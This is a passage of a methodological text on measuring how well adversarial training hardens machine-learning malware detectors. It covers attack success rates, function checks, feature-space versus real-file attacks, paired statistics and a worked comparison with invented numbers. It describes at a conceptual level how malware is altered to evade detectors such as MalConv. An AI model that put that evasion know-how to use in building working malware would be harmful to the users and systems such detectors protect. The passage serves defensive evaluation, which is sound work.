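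An attack survives preprocessing if its changes remain after any cleaning done before the model reads the file. Suppose an attack adds bytes to the end of a Windows program until MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, classifies it as benign. The program works as before because the new bytes never run. But if the detector first blanks out all bytes that never run, the additions no longer reach MalConv, which will probably flag the file again. Lucas and colleagues report that in earlier research, this step greatly reduced the success of such attacks and kept accuracy on benign files high. They add that an attacker could respond by disguising which bytes run, so testers need to attack the detector again with the cleaning step in place.

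The same problem affects Android attacks that only add entries to the manifest, since a cleaning step can delete permissions that the app never uses. Bostani and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that an attack is realistic as long as the malware still works. In a before-and-after comparison, both detectors should use the same cleaning step, because otherwise a fall in ASR may come from the cleaning rather than from adversarial training.

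### Counting broken samples

Suppose two detectors both catch the same 1,000 malware samples, and an attack alters every sample once for each detector. The tester then runs all the altered files:

| Outcome | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Evades and works | 540 | 100 |
| Evades but is broken | 60 | 200 |
| Caught and works | 360 | 200 |
| Caught and is broken | 40 | 500 |

The attack breaks far more files in the second test because it has to make larger changes to get past the hardened detector. The ASR depends on what the tester does with the broken files:

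| Treatment of broken files | ASR, undefended | ASR, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore whether files work | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
| Remove them from the numerator only | 540 / 1,000 = 54% | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Remove broken evading files from both | 540 / 940 = 57% | 100 / 800 = 13% |
| Remove all broken files from both | 540 / 900 = 60% | 100 / 300 = 33% |

The correct ASR excludes broken files from the numerator but keeps them in the denominator, because a broken file is a failed attempt. The attacker started with 1,000 pieces of malware that the undefended detector caught and got 540 of them past it in working order. Removing broken files from both counts leaves out the 700 attempts that ended in a broken program, which makes hardening look much less useful than it was.

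The one good reason to remove a sample from the denominator is that the original malware doesn't run on the test machine, so the tester can't tell whether an altered version works. Testers should exclude such samples before any attack, and for both detectors.

The attack should check whether files still work during the search, because checking only after it has finished can make the ASR too low. Many attacks stop at the first version that evades the detector. If that version is broken, the attack is counted as a failure, but a real attacker would notice and keep trying. In the example, continuing the search might produce working versions of 50 of the 200 broken files that evaded the hardened detector, which would raise the ASR against that detector from 10% to 15%.

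### Function checks and their limits

AIMED, an attack on Windows detectors, makes a series of edits to a malware file and runs the result in a sandbox. The detector scores the file only if it still works. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues limited AIMED to ten edits per file in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2023), because more edits produce more invalid programs.

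No general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so Pierazzi and colleagues count behaviour as preserved if the original and altered programs give the same results on every test in a set. A weak test checks only that the altered program starts without crashing. A stronger one runs both programs under the same conditions and compares what they do, such as which files they change and which addresses they contact.

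Even the stronger test can pass a file that the attack broke or reject one that still works. Some malware stays inactive in a sandbox, or waits for instructions from a server that no longer exists. The original and the altered file then both do nothing, so they pass the comparison even if the attack destroyed the harmful part. Other malware chooses random file names or depends on the clock, so two runs of the same unaltered file may look different.

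Testers can estimate both error rates. Running each original twice shows how often the check wrongly rejects a working file, and running deliberately damaged copies shows how often it accepts a broken one. If r is the first rate, a is the second and p is the share of evading files that pass the check, the share that really work is about:

$$w=\frac{p-a}{1-r-a}$$

With p at 65%, r at 5% and a at 20%, w is 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. This estimate relies on the damaged copies being as hard to recognise as the files that an attack breaks by accident, but they may be easier.

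Many Android studies infer from the attack's design that the modified apps still work, and don't run them to check. McFadden and colleagues argue that REPLICANT preserves the malware's behaviour because it only adds code taken from real apps, and they prevent it from adding pieces that would conflict. Bostani and colleagues ran no malicious code. The argument is reasonable, but added code can still cause a crash, for example if two parts of the app have the same name. Running a random sample of the modified apps would test the assumption and take little work. If 100 out of 100 work, the attack probably breaks fewer than 3% of the apps it modifies.

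### Malware with no evasive variant

An attack may also fail on a piece of malware because there is nothing for it to find. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, makes this argument formally. Let V(m) be all the versions of malware m that still work, and let D be a detector that returns 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The working versions that evade the detector are:

$$E(m,D)=\{m'\in V(m) : D(m')=0\}$$

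Every change has to preserve the malware's function, so V(m) is much smaller than the set of all possible files. If the detector catches every version in V(m), then E(m, D) is empty and no attack can succeed. Even if E(m, D) isn't empty, no fixed number of search steps guarantees that an attack will find a member.

The argument shows that malware without an evasive variant can exist, but not that any particular sample lacks one. Rullo's experiment suggests that such malware is rare for an ordinary detector. He ran 11 attacks against MalConv on 285 samples, five from each of 57 families. One attack, which adds benign content in a new space inside the file, found no evasive variant for 3.5% of the samples. Another, which edits fields in the file's header, found none for 99%. At least one of the 11 attacks found an evasive variant for all but 1.7% of the samples, or about five.

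The true share could be lower than 1.7%, because the attacks had only 15 or 80 steps and a longer search might have succeeded on the remaining five. It could also be higher. Rullo needed the altered files only for training, so he didn't run them. Some may be broken, and their originals may have no working version that evades MalConv.

Malware with no working, evasive variant has to stay in the denominator of the ASR, just like malware that an attack has no way to alter. Suppose 95 of 100 samples have such a variant before hardening and 40 do afterwards. An attack that finds every such variant would have an ASR of 95% before and 40% after. If the tester excluded the samples without one, the ASR would be 100% both times.

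The count should also include only original malware, not altered versions, because a rate calculated over versions would give the most weight to the malware that is easiest to disguise. Rullo let the attacks continue after their first success, and they produced 4,336 evading versions of the 285 samples. More than half of those versions came from a single attack.

### Hardening with unrealistic samples

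Developers would like to use fast feature-space attacks for hardening, even if the resulting samples don't correspond to working malware. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested it on a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that detects Windows malware. They altered 1,500 malware samples with one of four attacks, added the altered samples to the training data and retrained the model. PGD changed the features freely. MoEvA2, a search method, only allowed combinations of features that its rules defined as possible, and U-MoEvA2 was the same method without the rules. AIMED edited real files and checked that they still worked. They then attacked each model with AIMED, using only malware that the model detected before the attack. The ASRs below are 100% minus the robust accuracy they report.

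| Attack used in retraining | Samples that obey the feature rules | Accuracy on unaltered files | ASR of AIMED |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.60% | 23.75% |
| PGD | 0% | 90.60% | 23.17% |
| U-MoEvA2 | 2% | 90.71% | 24.65% |
| MoEvA2 | 100% | 90.60% | 24.25% |
| AIMED | 100% | 91.20% | 4.76% |

Training on any of the feature-space attacks made no meaningful difference. The change was less than one percentage point, which is about ten files at most in the undefended model's test of 1,069 samples. Using 6,000 unrealistic samples instead of 1,500 didn't help either. Training on AIMED worked well, but at the reported average of 45.3 seconds per sample, 1,500 samples would take about 19 hours on one machine, compared with three seconds for PGD.

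This is good evidence that these samples were useless for hardening this model, but weaker evidence that their lack of realism was the reason. In the only successful case, the model was both trained and tested on AIMED, so AIMED's advantage may come partly from using the same attack twice. The attacks also made changes of very different sizes. On average, PGD moved a sample 2% of the distance to the nearest correctly classified benign file, while AIMED moved it 42 times that distance. Models trained on small changes often fail against large ones, whether or not the changes are realistic. PGD also needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a separate neural network. The resulting samples may not have targeted the forest's weaknesses.

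Dyrmishi and colleagues' other experiments, in which they hardened neural networks that detect traffic from infected computers, support this more cautious reading. None of the PGD samples satisfied the rules for real traffic. Yet on one dataset, training on them raised robust accuracy against a realistic attack from 0% to 100%, as much as training on the realistic attack itself. Both attacks changed the features in similar directions and changed the same feature most. They conclude that unrealistic samples can help if they resemble realistic ones in which features they change, in what direction and by how much.

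Lucas and colleagues had more success on Windows with their "Greedy" method, which ignores file structure but gave MalConv some resistance to three attacks that preserve function. Bostani and colleagues found that the result depends on the model and the features. They recommend realistic samples for deep networks with a short feature list, such as RAMDA, and consider unrealistic ones acceptable for non-linear models with a long list, such as Drebin. They also dispute the finding that adding more unrealistic samples doesn't help, since their neural networks often became more robust when they altered a larger share of the training malware.

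Training on unrealistic samples can also make a detector worse at classifying unaltered apps. The table gives F1 on unaltered apps from the study by Bostani and colleagues. Within each row, all three training attacks were allowed to change the same number of features.

| Features and model | Undefended | Trained on PGD | Trained on JSMA | Trained on PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, neural network | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
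| Drebin, linear model | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Drebin, decision tree | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA, neural network | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA, linear model | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| RAMDA, decision tree | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

Training on PK-Greedy, the realistic attack, never lowered F1 by more than two points. Training on PGD lowered it by almost 20 points for the linear model with RAMDA features but hardly affected the neural networks. Bostani and colleagues suggest that unrealistic samples lie where no real malware can be, and that a model which learns to flag that region also misclassifies ordinary apps nearby. A linear model has to move its whole decision boundary to flag these samples, while a neural network can bend its boundary around them.

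The drop in F1 from training on PGD may be a tradeoff for robustness. Against PK-Greedy, the linear RAMDA model gained 74.9 points of robust accuracy from training on PGD and only 35.1 from training on PK-Greedy itself. But the PGD-trained model may just flag more apps of every kind, and F1 can't show whether it does.

Rullo's hardening method raises the same doubt because it trains the last layer of MalConv on invented points in the network's internal representation that don't correspond to any file. The hardened versions caught 558 of 570 recent malware samples, compared with 510 for the original, but their false positive rate was between 1% and 8%, while the original's was below 1%.

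### What feature-space tests can measure

Feature-space attacks are easier to justify for testing than for training. They are fast enough to run on thousands of samples at many perturbation budgets. They can use gradients to search thoroughly, and the tester can control exactly how many features change.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that malware can have a realistic evasive version only if a feature-space attack on it is possible within limits that allow every change a real edit could cause. Under those limits, the highest possible ASR in feature space is therefore at least as high as the highest possible ASR with real programs. If a certificate covered all those feature changes for a piece of malware, no real attack on it could succeed.

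A measured feature-space ASR doesn't have this guarantee, because the attack may miss solutions. The limits may also be too narrow. Adding one piece of code can change many features at once, so a real attack may far exceed a limit of ten feature changes. A detector could therefore have a low ASR in a feature-space test and a high one when the attack modifies real programs.

Feature-space tests can also overstate how much hardening helps, which is the main objection to them. Suppose hardening lowers a feature-space ASR from 90% to 20%, but all the attacks it stops relied on impossible combinations of features. The detector would be no safer from real malware. This is plausible, because none of the Windows PGD samples in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues satisfied even the simple rules for valid features.

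A practical compromise is to run the feature-space attack on every malware sample and build real programs from a random sample of its successes. If the attack succeeds on 400 of 1,000 malware samples, and 70 of 100 rebuilt programs both evade the detector and work, the ASR with working malware is about 0.40 × 0.70 = 28%. With 100 programs, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The attacker may also succeed with other versions of the malware that failed, so 28% is an estimate for this attack, not for the best possible one.

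The kind of test determines how much a tester can claim:

| Test | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|
| Feature-space attack | Hardening made the model harder or easier to fool with the stated changes to its input |
| Attack on real files, without running them | The detector accepts a certain share of the altered files, some of which may be broken |
| Attack on real files, with a function check | An attacker using this method can get at least this share of the tested malware past the model in working order |
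| The same attack on the whole product, including its cleaning steps | An attacker using this method can get at least this share past the product as its customers use it |

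## A full comparison worked through with numbers

Suppose a developer has hardened an Android malware detector by adversarial training and wants to know whether to replace the original with it. The numbers in this comparison are invented, except where they come from a named study. The developer sets both thresholds for an FPR of 1% and checks them on 20,000 separate benign apps, of which each detector flags 200. The test malware consists of 2,000 samples, all newer than the training data. Before any attack, the detectors classify them as follows:

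| | Hardened detects | Hardened misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detects | 1,840 | 60 | 1,900 |
| Undefended misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,860 | 140 | 2,000 |

The clean FNR is 100 / 2,000 = 5% for the undefended detector and 140 / 2,000 = 7% for the hardened one. The 1,840 samples that both detect are the common malware set.

The developer runs two attacks on each of these 1,840 samples, starting over for each detector. Both attacks edit real apps. In the training attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and may change up to 50 features. In the held-out attack, the attacker inserts code that the training attack never used, sees only the detector's verdicts, and may submit up to 500 versions of each app. An altered app counts as a success only if it evades the detector and still works.

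| Attack | Evade undefended | Evade hardened | ASR, undefended | ASR, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training attack | 1,472 | 92 | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Held-out attack | 1,288 | 736 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Either attack | 1,600 | 764 | 87.0% | 41.5% |

The last row is the per-sample worst case.

### Absolute and relative gain

The absolute gain is the fall in ASR, in percentage points. It is 75 points for the training attack, 30 for the held-out attack and 45.4 for the worst case. Bostani and colleagues calculate it from robust accuracy, as R_h − R_v, where R_h is the robust accuracy of the hardened detector and R_v that of the undefended one. They then divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the relative gain:

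$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

Robust accuracy here is 100 minus the ASR, so with both ASRs in percent the fraction becomes:

$$\frac{(100-\text{ASR}_h)-(100-\text{ASR}_v)}{100-(100-\text{ASR}_v)}=\frac{\text{ASR}_v-\text{ASR}_h}{\text{ASR}_v}=1-\frac{\text{ASR}_h}{\text{ASR}_v}$$

The relative gain is the proportion by which hardening reduces the number of successful attacks. It is 1 − 92 / 1,472, or about 94%, for the training attack, about 43% for the held-out attack, and 1 − 764 / 1,600, or about 52%, for the worst case. A developer who tested only with the training attack would report that hardening had almost eliminated successful attacks, even though an attacker who can use both methods still succeeds about half as often as before.

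Bostani and colleagues recommend the relative gain for comparing hardening across different models or feature lists, because undefended detectors don't all start from the same robust accuracy. Raising robust accuracy from 0% to 40% or from 50% to 90% is a gain of 40 points either way, but the relative gain is 40% in the first case and 80% in the second, where only 50 points were left to gain. Bostani and colleagues used this measure to compare neural networks hardened with JSMA at 20 different limits. Against PK-Greedy, the relative gain was above 50% for 12 of the 20 networks that used the Drebin features and for 17 of the 20 that used the much shorter RAMDA list.

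The relative gain can mislead when the initial ASR was low. In the study by Li and colleagues, MalGuise had an ASR of 12.9% against the undefended Windows detector and 3.2% against MalGuise (adv), the version trained on altered copies of both older and recent malware. That is a relative gain of 75% but an absolute gain of less than 10 points. The attack lowered the undefended detector's detection rate by only about nine points, so hardening against it could recover at most that much. But the clean detection rate of MalGuise (adv) was 39 points lower than the undefended detector's.

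The relative gain also magnifies small differences when the starting ASR is low. MalGuise's ASR was 15.0% against one of the detectors that Li and colleagues trained on PGD, about two points higher than against the undefended detector. The relative gain is therefore −16%, which looks like serious harm. With a starting ASR of 90%, the same two-point rise would give −2%. The relative gain has no lower limit (a rise from 2% to 6% gives −200%), and it can't be calculated if the undefended detector's ASR is zero.

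Relative gain is also a poor basis for choosing between two hardened detectors that started from different models. Suppose hardening lowers one detector's ASR from 90% to 45% and another's from 20% to 12%. The first has the higher relative gain, 50% against 40%, but the second is much harder to evade. Testers should report the relative gain together with the two ASRs used to calculate it.

### The false negative rate under attack

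The common set leaves out the 60 samples that only the undefended detector catches and the 20 that only the hardened one catches. The developer attacks these too, each against the detector that catches it. Of the 60, 53 evade the undefended detector, and of the 20, 17 evade the hardened one. In total, 1,600 + 53 = 1,653 samples evade the undefended detector and 764 + 17 = 781 evade the hardened one. Adding the malware that each detector missed from the start gives the FNR under attack:

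$$\text{Undefended: }\frac{100+1{,}653}{2{,}000}=87.65\%\qquad\text{Hardened: }\frac{140+781}{2{,}000}=46.05\%$$

If attackers altered all the malware, the undefended detector would catch 247 of the 2,000 samples and the hardened one would catch 1,079. The FNR falls by 41.6 points, somewhat less than the worst-case ASR does. Most of the difference between the two drops comes from the 160 samples outside the common set. Both detectors miss 150 of these under attack, so hardening can't help much there. As before, the calculation assumes that malware missed before it is altered is still missed afterward.

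### The paired test

A different 1,840 samples would have produced somewhat different ASRs, so the developer needs to know how much of the gain could be due to chance. Both detectors faced the same samples, which allows a comparison sample by sample. For the worst case over both attacks, the results are:

| | Evades hardened | Caught by hardened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evades undefended | 740 | 860 | 1,600 |
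| Caught by undefended | 24 | 216 | 240 |
| Total | 764 | 1,076 | 1,840 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the 884 samples that evade exactly one detector. It leaves out the 740 that evade both and the 216 that evade neither, because they don't show which detector is easier to evade. If the two detectors were equally easy to evade, each of the 884 samples would be as likely to evade only the hardened detector as only the undefended one.

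In 884 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 442, with a standard deviation of about 15. In the test, 860 of the 884 samples evade only the undefended detector, about 28 standard deviations above the expected number. The usual formula gives the square of that distance. With b = 860 and c = 24, it is:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{836^2}{884}\approx 791$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly explain a value of 791.

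The test shows that the detectors differ but doesn't show by how much. For that, the developer calculates a 95% interval for the difference in ASR, where N is the number of samples:

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

This gives 45.4 ± 2.4 points, or about 43 to 48. A similar calculation for the ratio of the two ASRs gives a relative gain of about 50% to 55%.

Treating the two results as coming from separate groups of malware would give a margin of ±2.7 points, only slightly wider than the paired margin. Pairing matters more for small differences. Suppose the developer trains a second hardened version, and 724 samples evade it instead of 764, a difference of 2.2 points. An unpaired calculation gives a margin of ±3.2 points, so the second version might be no better. But if 60 samples evade only the first version and 20 evade only the second, the paired margin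 is ±0.9 points, and the improvement is probably real for these two trained models.

The formulas become unreliable when only a few samples evade one detector but not the other. Testers should then calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. If five samples evade only the undefended detector and none evade only the hardened one, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. If six do and none evade only the hardened one, the probability falls to about 3%. Six is therefore the fewest such samples that can meet the usual 5% standard, and only if all six evade the same detector.

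The ±2.4-point margin is also valid only if the samples are independent, but malware comes in families whose members tend to behave alike. Suppose the 1,840 samples come from 92 families of 20 each, and changes in outcome have a correlation of 0.2 within a family. The variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, and the margin grows to about ±5.2 points. With real data, the developer can avoid guessing the correlation by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, recalculating the difference each time, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

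Neither margin covers a stronger attack or another training run.

Published tables often give a standard deviation for each detector, but this can't replace an interval for the difference between them. Li and colleagues report that the MalGuise attack had an ASR of 12.9% ± 8.8 against their undefended detector and 5.1% ± 3.1 against MalGuise (clean), the version trained on altered copies of recent malware only. The ranges overlap, but both detectors were tested on the same samples from the same five months. If the ASR was lower for MalGuise (clean) in every month, the evidence for an improvement would be much stronger than the overlap suggests. Subtracting one ASR from the other for each month, and reporting the spread of those differences, would show how consistent the difference was.

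### Newly exposed samples

The 24 samples that evade only the hardened detector make up 10% of the 240 samples that the undefended detector caught under both attacks. They have little effect on the overall gain, but hardening made evasion easier for an attacker who has one of them.

Some of the 24 samples may have been vulnerable before hardening, if the attacks on the undefended detector missed an evasive version. The developer can check by submitting the 24 files that evaded the hardened detector to the undefended one. If 15 of them evade it too, only 9 samples are newly exposed, and the undefended detector's worst-case ASR rises from 87.0% to 1,615 / 1,840 = 87.8%. An attack that makes random choices can also produce differences by chance, and running it twice against the same detector shows how many to expect.

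Even without an attack, the hardened detector also misses 60 samples that it caught before hardening. The clean FNR reflects a net increase of only 40 missed samples, because the hardened detector catches 20 that it used to miss.

Ordinary updates cause the same problem. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied detectors that developers update with new apps every three months. They call a sample that changes from a correct to an incorrect verdict a negative flip, and one that changes the other way a positive flip. Dividing each count by the number of samples gives the negative flip rate (NFR) and the positive flip rate (PFR). The overall loss of accuracy from an update is then:

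$$\text{Loss}=\text{NFR}-\text{PFR}$$

In the invented comparison, the NFR on malware is 60 / 2,000 = 3% and the PFR is 1%, so the loss is 2 points. An update with an NFR of 20% and a PFR of 18% would have the same loss but would let through far more malware that the detector used to catch.

Ghiani and colleagues found that up to 3% to 6% of malware went from detected to missed after an update, depending on the model and the update method. Updating a neural network on new apps alone gave an average NFR of 3.2% on malware in one dataset, and a linear model with the same features lost 6.1%. The neural network's rate on benign apps was below 0.5%. They studied routine updates, so these figures don't show how many detections hardening typically loses. But ordinary retraining could have caused some of the 60 lost detections, so a developer shouldn't blame adversarial training for all of them.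 A retrained control would show how many were due to retraining.

A lost detection matters because attackers can reuse old malware or change it slightly. An antivirus company can add signatures for the 60 known files, but as Ghiani and colleagues point out, signatures fail on slightly modified files.

They reduced the losses by adding a penalty during training. The penalty grows as the new model's output on a sample moves away from the old model's, and it has more weight on samples that the old model classified correctly. With one update method, it lowered the neural network's NFR on malware from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the TPR fell from 83.9% to 83.1%. In adversarial training, the same penalty would work against the hardening, because the undefended model classifies most adversarial samples as benign and the penalty would pull the new model towards those outputs. Applying it only to samples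 that the undefended model classified correctly would avoid this.

### No evasions in a small test

An ASR of 0% in a small test doesn't mean that the detector can't be evaded, even by the attack in the test. The smallest common malware set that Li and colleagues used had 54 samples. Suppose none of the 54 evades a hardened detector. If the attack's true ASR on malware of this kind is p, the chance of seeing no evasions is:

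$$(1-p)^{54}$$

With p at 2%, that chance is about 34%, so the result would not be surprising. The chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 5.4%. A quick approximation, often called the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of samples, giving 3 / 54 = 5.6%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the ASR is below about 5.6%.

This uncertainty can greatly affect the relative gain. If 7 of the 54 samples evaded the undefended detector, its ASR would be 13%, and the measured relative gain would be 100%. But if the true ASR after hardening were 5.6%, the relative gain would be only 57%, even taking the 13% as exact. To show that an ASR is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 samples with no evasions.

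### The break-even share

The hardened detector misses more ordinary malware and less altered malware, so the better choice depends on how common altered malware is. Let q be the share of malware that attackers alter to evade the detector. The overall FNR is:

$$\text{FNR}_{\text{overall}}=(1-q)\times\text{FNR}_{\text{clean}}+q\times\text{FNR}_{\text{attack}}$$

For the two detectors in the comparison, this gives:

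| Share of malware altered (q) | Overall FNR, undefended | Overall FNR, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| 4.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 46.3% | 26.5% |

Setting the two overall FNRs equal gives the break-even share. Hardening costs 2 points of clean FNR and saves 41.6 points of FNR under attack:

$$q^{*}=\frac{2}{2+41.6}\approx 4.6\%$$

The hardened detector misses less malware overall only if attackers alter more than about 4.6% of malware samples. Both detectors have the same false positive rate, so false alarms don't affect the choice.

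The break-even share is less certain than the gain in ASR because it depends heavily on the small difference in clean FNR. That difference comes from the 60 lost and 20 new detections, and its paired 95% interval is 2.0 ± 0.9 percentage points. Across that interval, the break-even share ranges from about 2.6% to 6.5%.

The break-even share also depends on which attacks real attackers use. If the ASRs on the common set hold for all detected malware, it is about 2.8% when attackers use only the training attack and 6.8% when they use only the held-out one. Testing with the training attack alone would therefore make hardening seem worthwhile at too low a share. If hardening gives no protection against the method attackers use, the undefended detector is better for any value of q.

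The formula treats every missed file as equally harmful. An operator may care more about altered malware, perhaps because an attacker who alters a file is more likely to have chosen a particular victim. If missing an altered file does five times as much harm as missing an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to 2 / (2 + 5 × 41.6), or about 1%.

An operator can't work out q from the hardening studies discussed earlier, because the researchers made the adversarial samples themselves. An operator can't work it out from the amount of new malware either. Ghiani and colleagues cite an estimate by the AV-TEST Institute, a testing organisation, of about 450,000 new malware samples a day. At the break-even share, more than 20,000 of those would have to be altered to evade this detector. Many new samples are automatically generated variants of older malware, but a variant made to avoid signatures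 counts towards q only if the changes also help it evade the machine-learning model.

An operator can try to measure q in its own files, but an estimate based only on detected malware would be much too low. Suppose attackers alter 1,000 of 10,000 pieces of malware, so q is 10%. The undefended detector catches about 124 of the altered files and 8,550 of the 9,000 unaltered ones, so altered files make up only 1.4% of the malware it detects. An operator who used 1.4% as q would keep the undefended detector, although the hardened one would miss about 236 fewer files.

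A better estimate would include malware the operator found in other ways, such as by investigating infections or by running a random sample of supposedly benign files in a sandbox. Even a good estimate may become outdated, because attackers can start altering more of their malware when the detector catches too much of it unaltered. An operator who can't estimate q can still ask whether it is likely to be above or below 4.6%, which is an easier question.

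### The report table

A single score can't support this kind of decision. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranks 30 Windows malware detectors by a score that combines F1 at deployment, F1 on later files, robustness to attack and speed, but an operator with powerful servers and many attackers would weight these four measures differently from someone protecting old laptops.

Ponte and colleagues measure robustness as the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of bytes the attack changed or inserted. The attacks range from a few bytes to several megabytes. On a scale up to one megabyte, changes of up to 1,000 bytes account for about 0.1% of the area, so two detectors could have almost the same robustness score even if one resisted small changes far better. They set most detectors to an FPR of 1% but leave certified detectors at a majority vote, because another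 threshold might interfere with the certificates. A table with a separate row for the FPR would show that difference.

Li and colleagues' summary table is a better model because it gives the ASR for each attack and budget, the clean TPR and the hours of computation. However, it averages each ASR over three operating points, which can hide a large range. DART (clean), trained and attacked with small PGD changes, had an average ASR of 28.6%, but its ASR was about 40% at an FPR of 0.5%, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. An operator needs the figure for the threshold it plans to use, so each operating point should have its own table.

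The table below reports the invented comparison in a form that testers can copy. Its intervals come from the paired formula, which also needs the number of samples that evade only one detector under each separate attack. Under the training attack, 1,386 samples evade only the undefended detector and 6 evade only the hardened one. Under the held-out attack, 592 evade only the undefended detector and 40 evade only the hardened one. Training takes 2 hours for the undefended detector and 30 hours for the hardened one, including generating adversarial samples. Testers should add a row for each further attack or budget and a column for the retrained control.

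| Measure | Undefended | Hardened | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating point: FPR on 20,000 benign apps | 1.0% | 1.0% | Set equal |
| Clean FNR, 2,000 malware samples | 5.0% | 7.0% | +2.0 ± 0.9 points |
| Clean detections lost and gained | – | – | 60 lost, 20 gained |
| ASR, training attack: full knowledge, 50 feature changes | 80.0% | 5.0% | −75.0 ± 2.0 points |
| ASR, held-out attack: verdicts only, 500 queries | 70.0% | 40.0% | −30.0 ± 2.3 points |
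| ASR, worst case over both attacks, 1,840 common samples | 87.0% | 41.5% | −45.4 ± 2.4 points |
| Relative gain, worst case | – | – | 52% (50% to 55%) |
| Newly exposed samples, worst case | – | – | 24 of 1,840 |
| FNR under attack, all 2,000 samples | 87.65% | 46.05% | −41.6 ± 2.3 points |
| Break-even share of altered malware | – | – | 4.6% (2.6% to 6.5%, from the clean FNR alone) |
| Training time, including attacks | 2 hours | 30 hours | +28 hours |
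| Time to score one app | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds | None |
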